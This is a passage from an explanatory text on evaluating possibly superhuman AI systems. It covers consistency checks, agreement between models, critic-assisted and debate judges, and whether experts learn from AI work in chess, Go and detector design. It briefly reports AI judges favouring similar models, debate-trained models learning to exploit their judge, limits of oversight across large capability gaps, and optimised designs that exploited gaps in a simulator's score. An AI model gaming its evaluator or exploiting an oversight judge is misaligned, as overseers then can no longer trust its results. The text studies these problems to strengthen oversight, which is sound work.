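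In 64% of pairs, the cancer scan is from hospital A and the healthy one is from hospital B, so the program is right. In 4%, the hospitals are reversed and the program is wrong. In the remaining 32%, both scans are from the same hospital, so the program picks at random and is right half the time, which adds 16%. In total, it is right in 64% + 16% = 80% of pairs.

More pairs from the same two hospitals would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. The program can detect a difference that radiologists may not see, but the difference is between the two hospitals. If both scans in each pair came from the same hospital, the score would fall to 50%.

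### Running the test

An evaluator could test a program on scans that radiologists have read as clear. The evaluator would use later medical records to pair each patient who developed cancer with one who stayed healthy, matching them by age, sex, hospital, scanner and year.

Matching can also remove real signals. Unexplained weight loss can be an early sign of pancreatic cancer, so an evaluator who matched patients by weight might hide part of what a good program detects. It is therefore worth reporting the score with and without matching on any doubtful trait.

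The program must have no access to the answers. File names, dates and text printed on the image can all reveal them. The order of the scans can too, so a coin toss should decide which scan in each pair comes first. Radiologists should try the same pairs to test whether people can see the difference.

The evaluator should fix the number of pairs and the pass mark in advance. With 200 pairs and a pass mark of 115, a program that is only guessing will pass about 2% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 60% will pass about 79% of the time. An evaluator who checks the score every 20 pairs and stops as soon as it looks significant will pass a guessing program several times as often.

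Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. This would catch the program that only recognises hospital A, but not a program whose accidental cue is the same everywhere. For example, most hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so a program that recognises portable X-rays could seem to detect serious illness in any of those hospitals.

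### What else the test requires

This kind of test requires somebody to think of the question and have the answers. Researchers could test for sex and race because hospitals routinely record both. If a retina also showed something that no hospital records, the same networks might be able to detect it, but researchers would have no records to check their answers against. Finding an ability that nobody has thought to ask about requires a different method.

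A score of 50% shows only that this program, trained and questioned in this way, did not tell the two kinds of image apart, and another program might be able to.

A program that passes may also make no use of the difference in its ordinary work. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took a network trained only to find disease and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race, leaving the other layers unchanged. The AUCs were between 0.80 and 0.86, so the network's internal calculations already contained information about race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, stress that this does not show that a network uses the information when it diagnoses patients. Their network, trained on fewer images and only on frontal views, reached an AUC of just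 0.64 for race.

A system that can detect a difference may not be able to use it well, as the photocopier that passes Mahran's echo test shows. How much more the system needs in order to use the difference depends on what it can tell apart. A program that can always tell which of two chess positions is better for it can play very well by comparing the positions its moves would lead to. A program that can tell which of two patients will develop cancer has identified someone who needs help, but doctors still have to find out which treatment would work.

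## What to do without results or proofs: consistency, agreement and AI-assisted judges

Suppose an AI system forecasts how a new pension law will affect poverty in 2050. Nobody can score the forecast for decades, no proof could confirm it, and there is no recorded answer to use in a blind test. An evaluator who has to decide about the system this year can still look for contradictions between its forecasts, compare them with a separately built system's forecasts, or ask a human judge assisted by other AI systems.

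### Answers that cannot all be right

Comparing two answers can expose a mistake that neither would reveal alone. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general test. The evaluator picks inputs that satisfy a relation P, chosen so that the correct answers must satisfy a relation Q. If the system's answers violate Q, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

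In one of their examples, a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the cup without getting through it. An evaluator can check this without knowing how good Argentina is.

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, the superhuman program that also featured in the study of brilliant moves. They generated 200,000 positions with no pawns and no possibility of castling. Only pawn moves and castling depend on direction, so rotating or mirroring the board in these positions cannot change who is winning. Leela rates each position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

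Some failures could make Leela lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

When Leela searched eight times as much before rating a position, the number of failures fell only 3- to 6.6-fold. Random sampling missed many failures. An algorithm that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many of the larger contradictions as random sampling did.

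These experiments date from 2023, when Leela was already far better than any human. An evaluator who took contradictions as proof that a system was no better than people would have been wrong about Leela. Grandmasters probably contradict themselves too, but Fluri and colleagues did not test them on the same positions.

### Consistent but wrong

A system can also pass consistency checks without any ability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires two wordings of the same question to get the same answer. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten, including these two.

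The forecaster fails a check on conditional probabilities. The chance that A and B both happen must equal the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the forecaster gives 0.5.

That check was also one of the best guides to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and compared this with the models' Brier scores, where higher is worse. For conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For events and their opposites, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so the simplest check was of little use. They tested only a small range of models, and part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

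Even a forecaster that passes all ten checks may have no skill. It could invent one complete future, down to every election result, then give 100% to whatever happens in that future and 0% to everything else. It would never contradict itself, but would be wrong about most things that are hard to predict.

Developers can remove contradictions between forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but correcting it takes evidence about which one. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of reconciling the forecasts of a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A language model with no special training for the task removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. They then trained a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before adjusting it. This removed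 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

The best recent models contradict themselves much less. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on questions that depend on a hidden fact, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also gives the source's latest report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. These estimates imply a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% chance that the report is true. If the model gives 65% when asked directly, it has contradicted itself.

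OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were inconsistent by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Potash could also compute the true probabilities. When he measured error and inconsistency on the same scale, GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency, so checking consistency alone would have missed most of the error.

Consistency checks are more useful for choosing which answers to distrust. Within every model Potash tested, the more inconsistent answers tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because when two ways of estimating the same probability give very different results, at least one must be far off.

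### When two systems agree

Suppose two companies separately build programs to find early cancer, and both flag a scan that looks healthy to every radiologist. Either the scan contains a sign of cancer that people cannot see, or both programs have made the same mistake. Their agreement is stronger evidence of cancer when they are less likely to make the same mistake.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two systems wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

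p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

In a hypothetical example, radiologists have read 20,000 scans as clear, 200 from people who will develop cancer and 19,800 from people who will not. Each program flags half of the scans from people who will develop cancer and 5% of the others. In the correlated case, the correlation between programs is ρ = 0.3 within each group, which is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models.

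| Scans flagged by | Will develop cancer | Will stay healthy | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| Both, with independent errors | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.3 | 65 | 332 | 16% |
| Both, if the programs are identical | 100 | 990 | 9% |

If two programs' errors are independent, a flag is more than five times as likely to be right when the second program also flags the scan. Even a modest correlation between their errors removes most of that benefit. The evaluator can't tell from one scan whether the errors are correlated, because two flags look the same either way.

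Agreement is much stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. If two systems are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they give the same correct answer to 64% of yes/no questions and the same wrong answer to 4%, so the answers they agree on are right 94% of the time. With a hundred possible answers and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the answers they agree on would be right 99.9% of the time. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two systems that both treat percentage changes as linear, as the faulty answers in GSM8K do, will make the same mistake.

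### Why systems make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often use one model's output to train another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 130 models. They adjusted for accuracy, because two very accurate models often agree even if they have nothing in common. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81%. After this adjustment, more capable models still made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

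*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more similar among more accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. These studies covered models that are now old, and the trend may not have continued. If it has, agreement among the best systems is poorer evidence of correctness than agreement among weaker ones, and evaluators have the fewest other ways to check the best systems.

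Choosing models from different developers can do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their internal calculations as well as their answers. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. These models accepted false claims fairly often, so many of their errors would overlap by chance. In the scan example, each program is rarely wrong about healthy people, so the correlation matters far more.

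Adding more models has similar limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Similarity also affects how models judge each other. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested tended to favour models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, marking without an answer key, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on a multiple-choice version with known answers the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

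### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring ρ requires questions with known answers. Without them, an evaluator can still find some shared errors with a consistency check. Gorbett and colleagues give two systems pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both systems accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the false one. The evaluator can count this shared error without knowing which claim is false.

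In their illustration, two systems both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of these, they also accept the true claim, so the evaluator counts six shared errors. In the other four, they accept only the false claim, which the evaluator cannot tell from a confident correct answer. The count is therefore a minimum. It can fall close to zero if developers train the systems to answer opposite claims consistently, even if the systems still share many errors.

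The first cases to examine are those where two systems agree with each other but disagree with people. When the systems also agree with people, they may have learned the answer from people. But two systems can also disagree with people because they share an error. If two cancer programs have both learned to recognise portable X-ray machines, which are used for very ill patients, they may flag the same patients without detecting any tumours.

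Requiring agreement can also hide the best system. Suppose one program detects a kind of tumour that no other program can. The others will miss it, so an evaluator who acts only when at least two programs flag a patient will discard the first program's most valuable results.

### Giving the judge a critic

An AI critic can also help a human judge by looking for faults in another system's work. A judge who cannot find an error in a long computer program can often confirm one if the critic names an input on which the program fails, because that input is a certificate that the program is wrong. If the critic only says that the program looks unreliable, the judge still has to decide which system to believe.

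*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. A strong model solved each problem and defended its solution. In one condition, a critic also argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model that could see the problem and the solution then decided whether the solution was correct.

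Accuracy would be misleading here because if 90% of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judge who accepts everything would score only 0.47.

The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges tended to repeat its opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an evaluator can test beforehand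 whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its objections.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one good critique gave most of the benefit. Critics also invent faults, as Elasky and colleagues note, citing earlier research on summaries and code. A judge who trusts every objection will reject good work, including superhuman work that looks strange.

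### Debate in front of people

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers and letting a judge pick the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 non-experts on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

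Debate corrected some of the judges' false beliefs, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. But the 507 people were spread over five experiments, and with around a hundred judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining the judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

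Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model. It also fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though this drop could be due to chance.

### When the gap is too wide

All of these judges were weaker than the systems they judged, but a superhuman system could be much further ahead of its judge. A stronger system has more useful information to offer a judge, but it can also make arguments that the judge cannot check. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

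In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseer affects debate. They measured general ability with Elo ratings based on which model's answers people prefer. In their main experiment, better judges picked the right side more often, but better debaters were hardly any more persuasive. They then extended these trends to a strong system overseen by a weaker one. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses. This suggests that an assisted judge can do little better than chance, although the exact gap at which debate stops working is uncertain because the estimate relies on fitted curves and models that are now old.

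A different debate format can help at the same gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows the two stronger models to revise their positions. The models look for the exact point on which they disagree, examine the evidence on it, and either reach agreement or leave the judge with a narrower question. On very hard exam questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

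This improvement leaves the judge vulnerable to mistakes that both models share, because the judge will usually accept an answer they agree on. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth. A standard debate, by contrast, requires someone to argue against the popular answer.

### Measuring an assisted judge

An experimenter can test how far to trust an AI-assisted judge by asking questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge does not. The answers might come from experts in another field, a computer-checked proof, or events that happened after the judge last had access to the news. The judge answers first alone and then with the AI's help, and cannot look anything up. Measuring the judge's opinion beforehand, as Carro and colleagues did, separates what the judge learned from what they already knew.

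The test must include enough wrong answers from the system. Suppose the system is right on 100 questions and wrong on 100 others. A judge working alone accepts 70 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, while a judge with a critic's help accepts 90 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The critic has helped, and 75% of the accepted answers are now right. But if the system is right on only one in ten of the questions that matter, a judge with the same error rates will be wrong about 75% of the answers it accepts.

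The judge's confidence can also indicate which verdicts are more likely to be right. In Carro and colleagues' data, 61.3% of judgements after a debate were right. Among the 27.6% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. An evaluator could use only confident verdicts, but would then have no verdict on most questions.

The test questions should be hard for the same reason as the real ones. Some early debate experiments let the AI systems read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate helped the judges, but it helped less when they could read the passage too. When the passage is hidden, the judge mainly lacks information, which a debater can quote, but a judge of superhuman work may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

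The gap in ability between the system and its judges also has to be realistic, which is difficult because every test question must have a known answer. An evaluator can give the same system weaker and weaker judges and measure how quickly their accuracy falls, much as one can test a human panel with planted items. If accuracy is close to guessing even at a small gap, the method is unlikely to work at a larger one. Accuracy that holds up is encouraging, but it could still fall at a gap nobody has tested.

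Good results for a judge also go out of date once a developer trains a system to win that judge's approval, so the evaluator has to test the judge again. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with debate made models better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

### Using the methods together

For the pension law, an evaluator could start by asking the system several hundred related questions about other years, age groups and versions of the law. This takes little effort, and contradictions between the answers would show which forecasts to distrust. A separately built system could answer the same questions, and the evaluator would then select forecasts on which the two systems agree with each other but disagree with the best economists. A critic would look for faults in each selected forecast, and a judge whose accuracy the evaluator had measured on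 shorter-term forecasts would decide whether the criticism was right.

An error in one shared source could go undetected at every step. Suppose both systems and the critic learned from the same influential studies, which overestimate how long people will keep working. The forecasts would be consistent because they all follow from the same wrong number. The two systems would agree and the critic would find no fault, so the judge would have nothing to check. An evaluator who treated these results as independent evidence would become very confident in a mistake. A second system that works differently, such as a simulation built directly from tax records, would be more likely to expose the error.

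To show that the system is better than the best economists, an evaluator needs evidence that it is right where they are wrong. Consistency cannot provide this, because the economists' forecasts may be just as consistent. Agreement cannot distinguish a shared insight from a shared error, and the judge's record comes from easier questions. If the system's forecasts pass all three checks, the evaluator has good reason to pay for a better test, such as trying the law in a few randomly chosen regions and asking both the system and the economists to predict what the results will be after two years.

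## Whether people can learn from the system's work

Economists who doubt an AI system's pension forecasts could spend a month studying them and then make their own forecasts on other questions. If they do better than equally good colleagues who spent the month studying the best human forecasts, the system's work must have contained something useful that they lacked. The test measures only the economists' own forecasts, which can be about next year, so nobody has to wait until 2050 to check the system's.

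The economists have to get better at forecasting, not just at predicting the system's forecasts. An astrologer's students can learn to guess what the astrologer will say without learning anything about the future. Even if the economists improve, that doesn't prove the system is better than they are overall, since a strong player can learn a useful trick from a weaker one.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

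In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and tried to teach these ideas to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the results in detail.

AlphaZero chooses a move using a neural network, which suggests promising moves, and a search that plays out possible continuations. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers, so that the weighted sum for a position measures how strongly the idea is present.

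To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they picked positions where two strong versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with weaker ones it had considered. They then looked for weights that gave the chosen continuation a higher total at every step, while keeping the weights as small as possible, which leaves most of them at zero. (For plans that avoid something, the total had to be lower.)

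Suppose the network represented each position with only three numbers. The chosen continuation passes through (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), and the rejected one through (2, 1, 4) and then (4, 2, 0). Putting all the weight on the second number gives the chosen continuation a higher score at both steps, because 5 is more than 1 and 6 is more than 2. Neither the first nor the third number does this on its own. The real lists had up to 16,384 numbers.

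Most of the weights found this way were useless or described a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether an idea could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that agreed with the final one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. A version trained on examples of the idea improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

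The second filter selected for novelty, which does not by itself indicate quality. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each idea's set of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept an idea only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles then took part. Each worked on three or four ideas, with four puzzles for each idea. They first solved the puzzles unaided. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

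| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and only then brings it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White is then better, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its old square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

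Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven standard errors. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the ideas must be at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors. Even so, if the teaching had no effect, chance would produce a change this large only about 2% of the time.

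The human study had no comparison group of untaught grandmasters, so something other than teaching or chance could explain the players' improvement. By the final phase, they knew that the answers tended to be strange, and may have found more of them just by looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think grandmasters are less prone to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway. The machine students had a comparison group trained on random positions, and a second group of grandmasters could have studied random AlphaZero positions in the same way. Schut and colleagues describe the human study as a proof of concept.

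Marking the grandmasters by their agreement with AlphaZero has the same weakness as the astrologer's class. A grandmaster who learned which moves AlphaZero tends to play would score higher even where another move was equally good. AlphaZero's moves are probably better in most of these positions, because it is so much stronger than any person, but its strength had already been established by other evidence. An evaluator could not mark students this way in a field where nobody knows whether the system is any good.

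### Seventy years of professional Go

Professional Go has provided a much larger, unplanned experiment. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs the following year, professionals could study superhuman play every day. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game.

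One study used the Go program KataGo to score each move. If KataGo's preferred move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player loses three points and scores 97 out of 100. Average scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves, especially early in the game. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the gain in their data levelled off at about two points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

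Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before. Before the programs appeared, these moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.1 points.

An obvious explanation is that players memorised what the programs did. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people and a program choose the same move, which suggests at least some copying. Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where copying would be difficult:

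- About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves also improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new in the records, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too.
- Players chose better replies just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred moves.

These results make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they do not rule out looser copying. Someone who remembers a typical pattern, or the program's second choice, could do better in all three tests.

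Whether the players copied the programs' moves hardly matters for detecting superhuman ability. If the copied moves were better than the ones the players would have chosen themselves, the programs had an ability the players lacked. Copying matters more for judging whether the players understood why the moves were good.

A more serious problem is that the players learned from KataGo or similar programs, which were also used to grade their moves. If such programs overrate certain moves, players who adopt those moves will seem to improve. Game results cannot show whether the players really improved, because they mostly play one another and, as a group, will win half of those games however much they all improve. KataGo's strength makes a large error unlikely, but the gains were only a couple of points, so a small error could explain them.

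The Go data include something like a control group. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may have held them back in other ways, but the comparison makes it less likely that the rise came from better training in general.

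An experiment could randomly assign experts to study either the system's work or the best human work for the same number of hours. Both groups would then answer new questions whose correct answers come from an independent source, such as questions about scans from patients whose later diagnoses are on record. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% correct, the experiment would need about 400 answers from each group, or 20 experts answering 20 questions each. It would need more if the experts differ a lot in ability.

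### Detectors that looked like a mess

Physicists have learned from AI work that at first made no sense to them. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, bounces laser light along two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes an arm's length by less than the width of a proton. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to search for better detector designs (*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, 2023).

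Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam of light in two. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it. The program can therefore turn the grid into many different detectors, including a version of LIGO, by adjusting up to 463 numbers.

A simulator calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. As a baseline, Krenn and colleagues re-optimised more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, for each scientific target, so that a new design could beat it only by having a better layout. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found more than 50 layouts that did. The best layouts' largest gains in sensitivity ranged from 2.2-fold to 5.3-fold, depending on the target. For the aftermath of neutron star collisions, the average gain was 4.1-fold. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69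 times the volume of space (4.1³), so it could record about 69 times as many of these events.

These figures come from a simulation, since nobody has built one of these detectors, and some of Urania's designs scored well because of gaps in that simulation. When Krenn and colleagues tested fewer frequencies, Urania produced designs with narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies. Other designs used such short light paths that heat in the mirror coatings would have caused unacceptable noise, which the original score ignored. Krenn and colleagues then raised the minimum path from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's group, lists other effects that the score still leaves out, including ground vibration and errors in aligning the mirrors.

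Adhikari says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the program's first designs were "really not comprehensible by people", and that he would have called them ridiculous if his students had brought them to him. The researchers removed the parts that made no difference and spent months working out what the rest did. One design added a three-kilometre ring where light circulated before reaching the sensor. Adhikari's team realised that the ring was probably reducing quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. He estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start if its builders had known what the program found.

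Caltech Experimental Gravity calls the discoveries "superhuman" because they use physics that human designers had missed, although in the case of the ring, other physicists apparently knew of it. The label is therefore best supported as a comparison with people who design detectors, on the task of finding a layout that scores well in this simulator.

Krenn had already seen people learn from such designs with an earlier program, MELVIN, which invented experiments in quantum physics. Its output could take days or weeks to understand, but Krenn told Scientific American that once his team understood one solution, they could generalise it immediately. Applying an idea to a new case is better evidence of learning than describing it, and the grandmasters also had to do this in their final puzzles.

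Another of Krenn's designs was a new way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted. It looked nothing like the standard method, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine, "I was convinced that it must be wrong." A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team in China reported building the experiment successfully.

### What people cannot learn

People learned something in all these cases, so the cases cannot show how much people were unable to learn, though one of the detectors hints at it. Krenn and colleagues accepted a version of the neutron star design that was half as sensitive as the original because it was simple enough to explain. Measuring Urania's ability by what physicists could learn from the simpler version would have underestimated it.

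The chess study excluded hard lessons even more thoroughly. It searched only for ideas that fit a simple set of weights, discarded those that a weaker program could not learn, and taught the rest to some of the best players alive. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for familiar human ideas in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could identify ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. People might still be able to learn what those deeper layers compute, but existing chess vocabulary would probably be a poor way to teach it.

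People can learn almost nothing from some superhuman abilities. A table of the best move in every chess position with seven pieces or fewer plays those positions perfectly, yet a grandmaster could study it for a year and improve very little. Schut and colleagues note that superhuman play can also come from sheer computing power. People cannot copy play that depends on examining millions more positions than they can.

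If experts study a system's work and do not improve, the evaluator learns nothing about the system's ability. The work may be worthless, the teaching may have been bad, or the work may be too advanced for the experts to follow.

### Is a proof that nobody understands worth anything?

Whether people can learn from a system's work is a problem for evaluators, and the Riemann proof has also made it an argument about the purpose of mathematics. Proof checkers have accepted the proof, but hardly anyone has learned much from it so far. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to understand a proof, gain insight from it, and share it. On their account, proofs have had a special status because a reader can in principle work through one and come to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Formal proofs have long been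 the ideal because a machine can check every step. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

However, a person can check a proof without gaining insight from it. Someone who read one line of the Riemann library every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would finish its 17 million lines in about 23 years. Even a reader who confirmed every line might have no idea why the hypothesis is true. The objection about taking someone's word is partly an objection to length, so a shorter formal proof would weaken it, but the demand for insight would remain.

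Seven months before the Riemann proof, the mathematician David Bessis made the case for insight in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves, and supports it with an example from his own work. One of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was seeing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts to express it. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other mathematicians and helped him solve a well-known problem. Yet he says that mathematicians get no credit for definitions and that the best jobs go to people who prove the hardest theorems.

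Bessis's example also matters for measuring ability, because a proof checker does not measure how useful a definition is. A system could therefore be superhuman at proving theorems while its skill at inventing concepts remained unknown. An evaluator could measure that skill by giving one group of mathematicians the system's definitions and another group the standard ones, then comparing how many new problems each group solved.

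Borretti (2026), in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, expects human understanding to stop mattering. He predicts that AI systems will use new mathematics to do science, and the science to do engineering, without anyone understanding any of it. He expects companies that insist on understanding the results to lose to those that don't. He also predicts that learning enough to get from school mathematics to the frontier will eventually take more than a lifetime. Borretti says he states these predictions as certain only for simplicity. He thinks the best counterargument is that AI may progress more slowly in fields where nobody can formally check the answers.

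If he is right, people will still be able to see whether the finished devices work, but they may find out late. Krenn and colleagues noticed the heat problem in their detectors before anyone had spent money on building one, and they knew enough physics to see what the score had left out. A company that skipped this check would save months of work but might build a detector that did not perform as promised. Human understanding would keep this advantage unless other AI systems became better than people at finding such faults.

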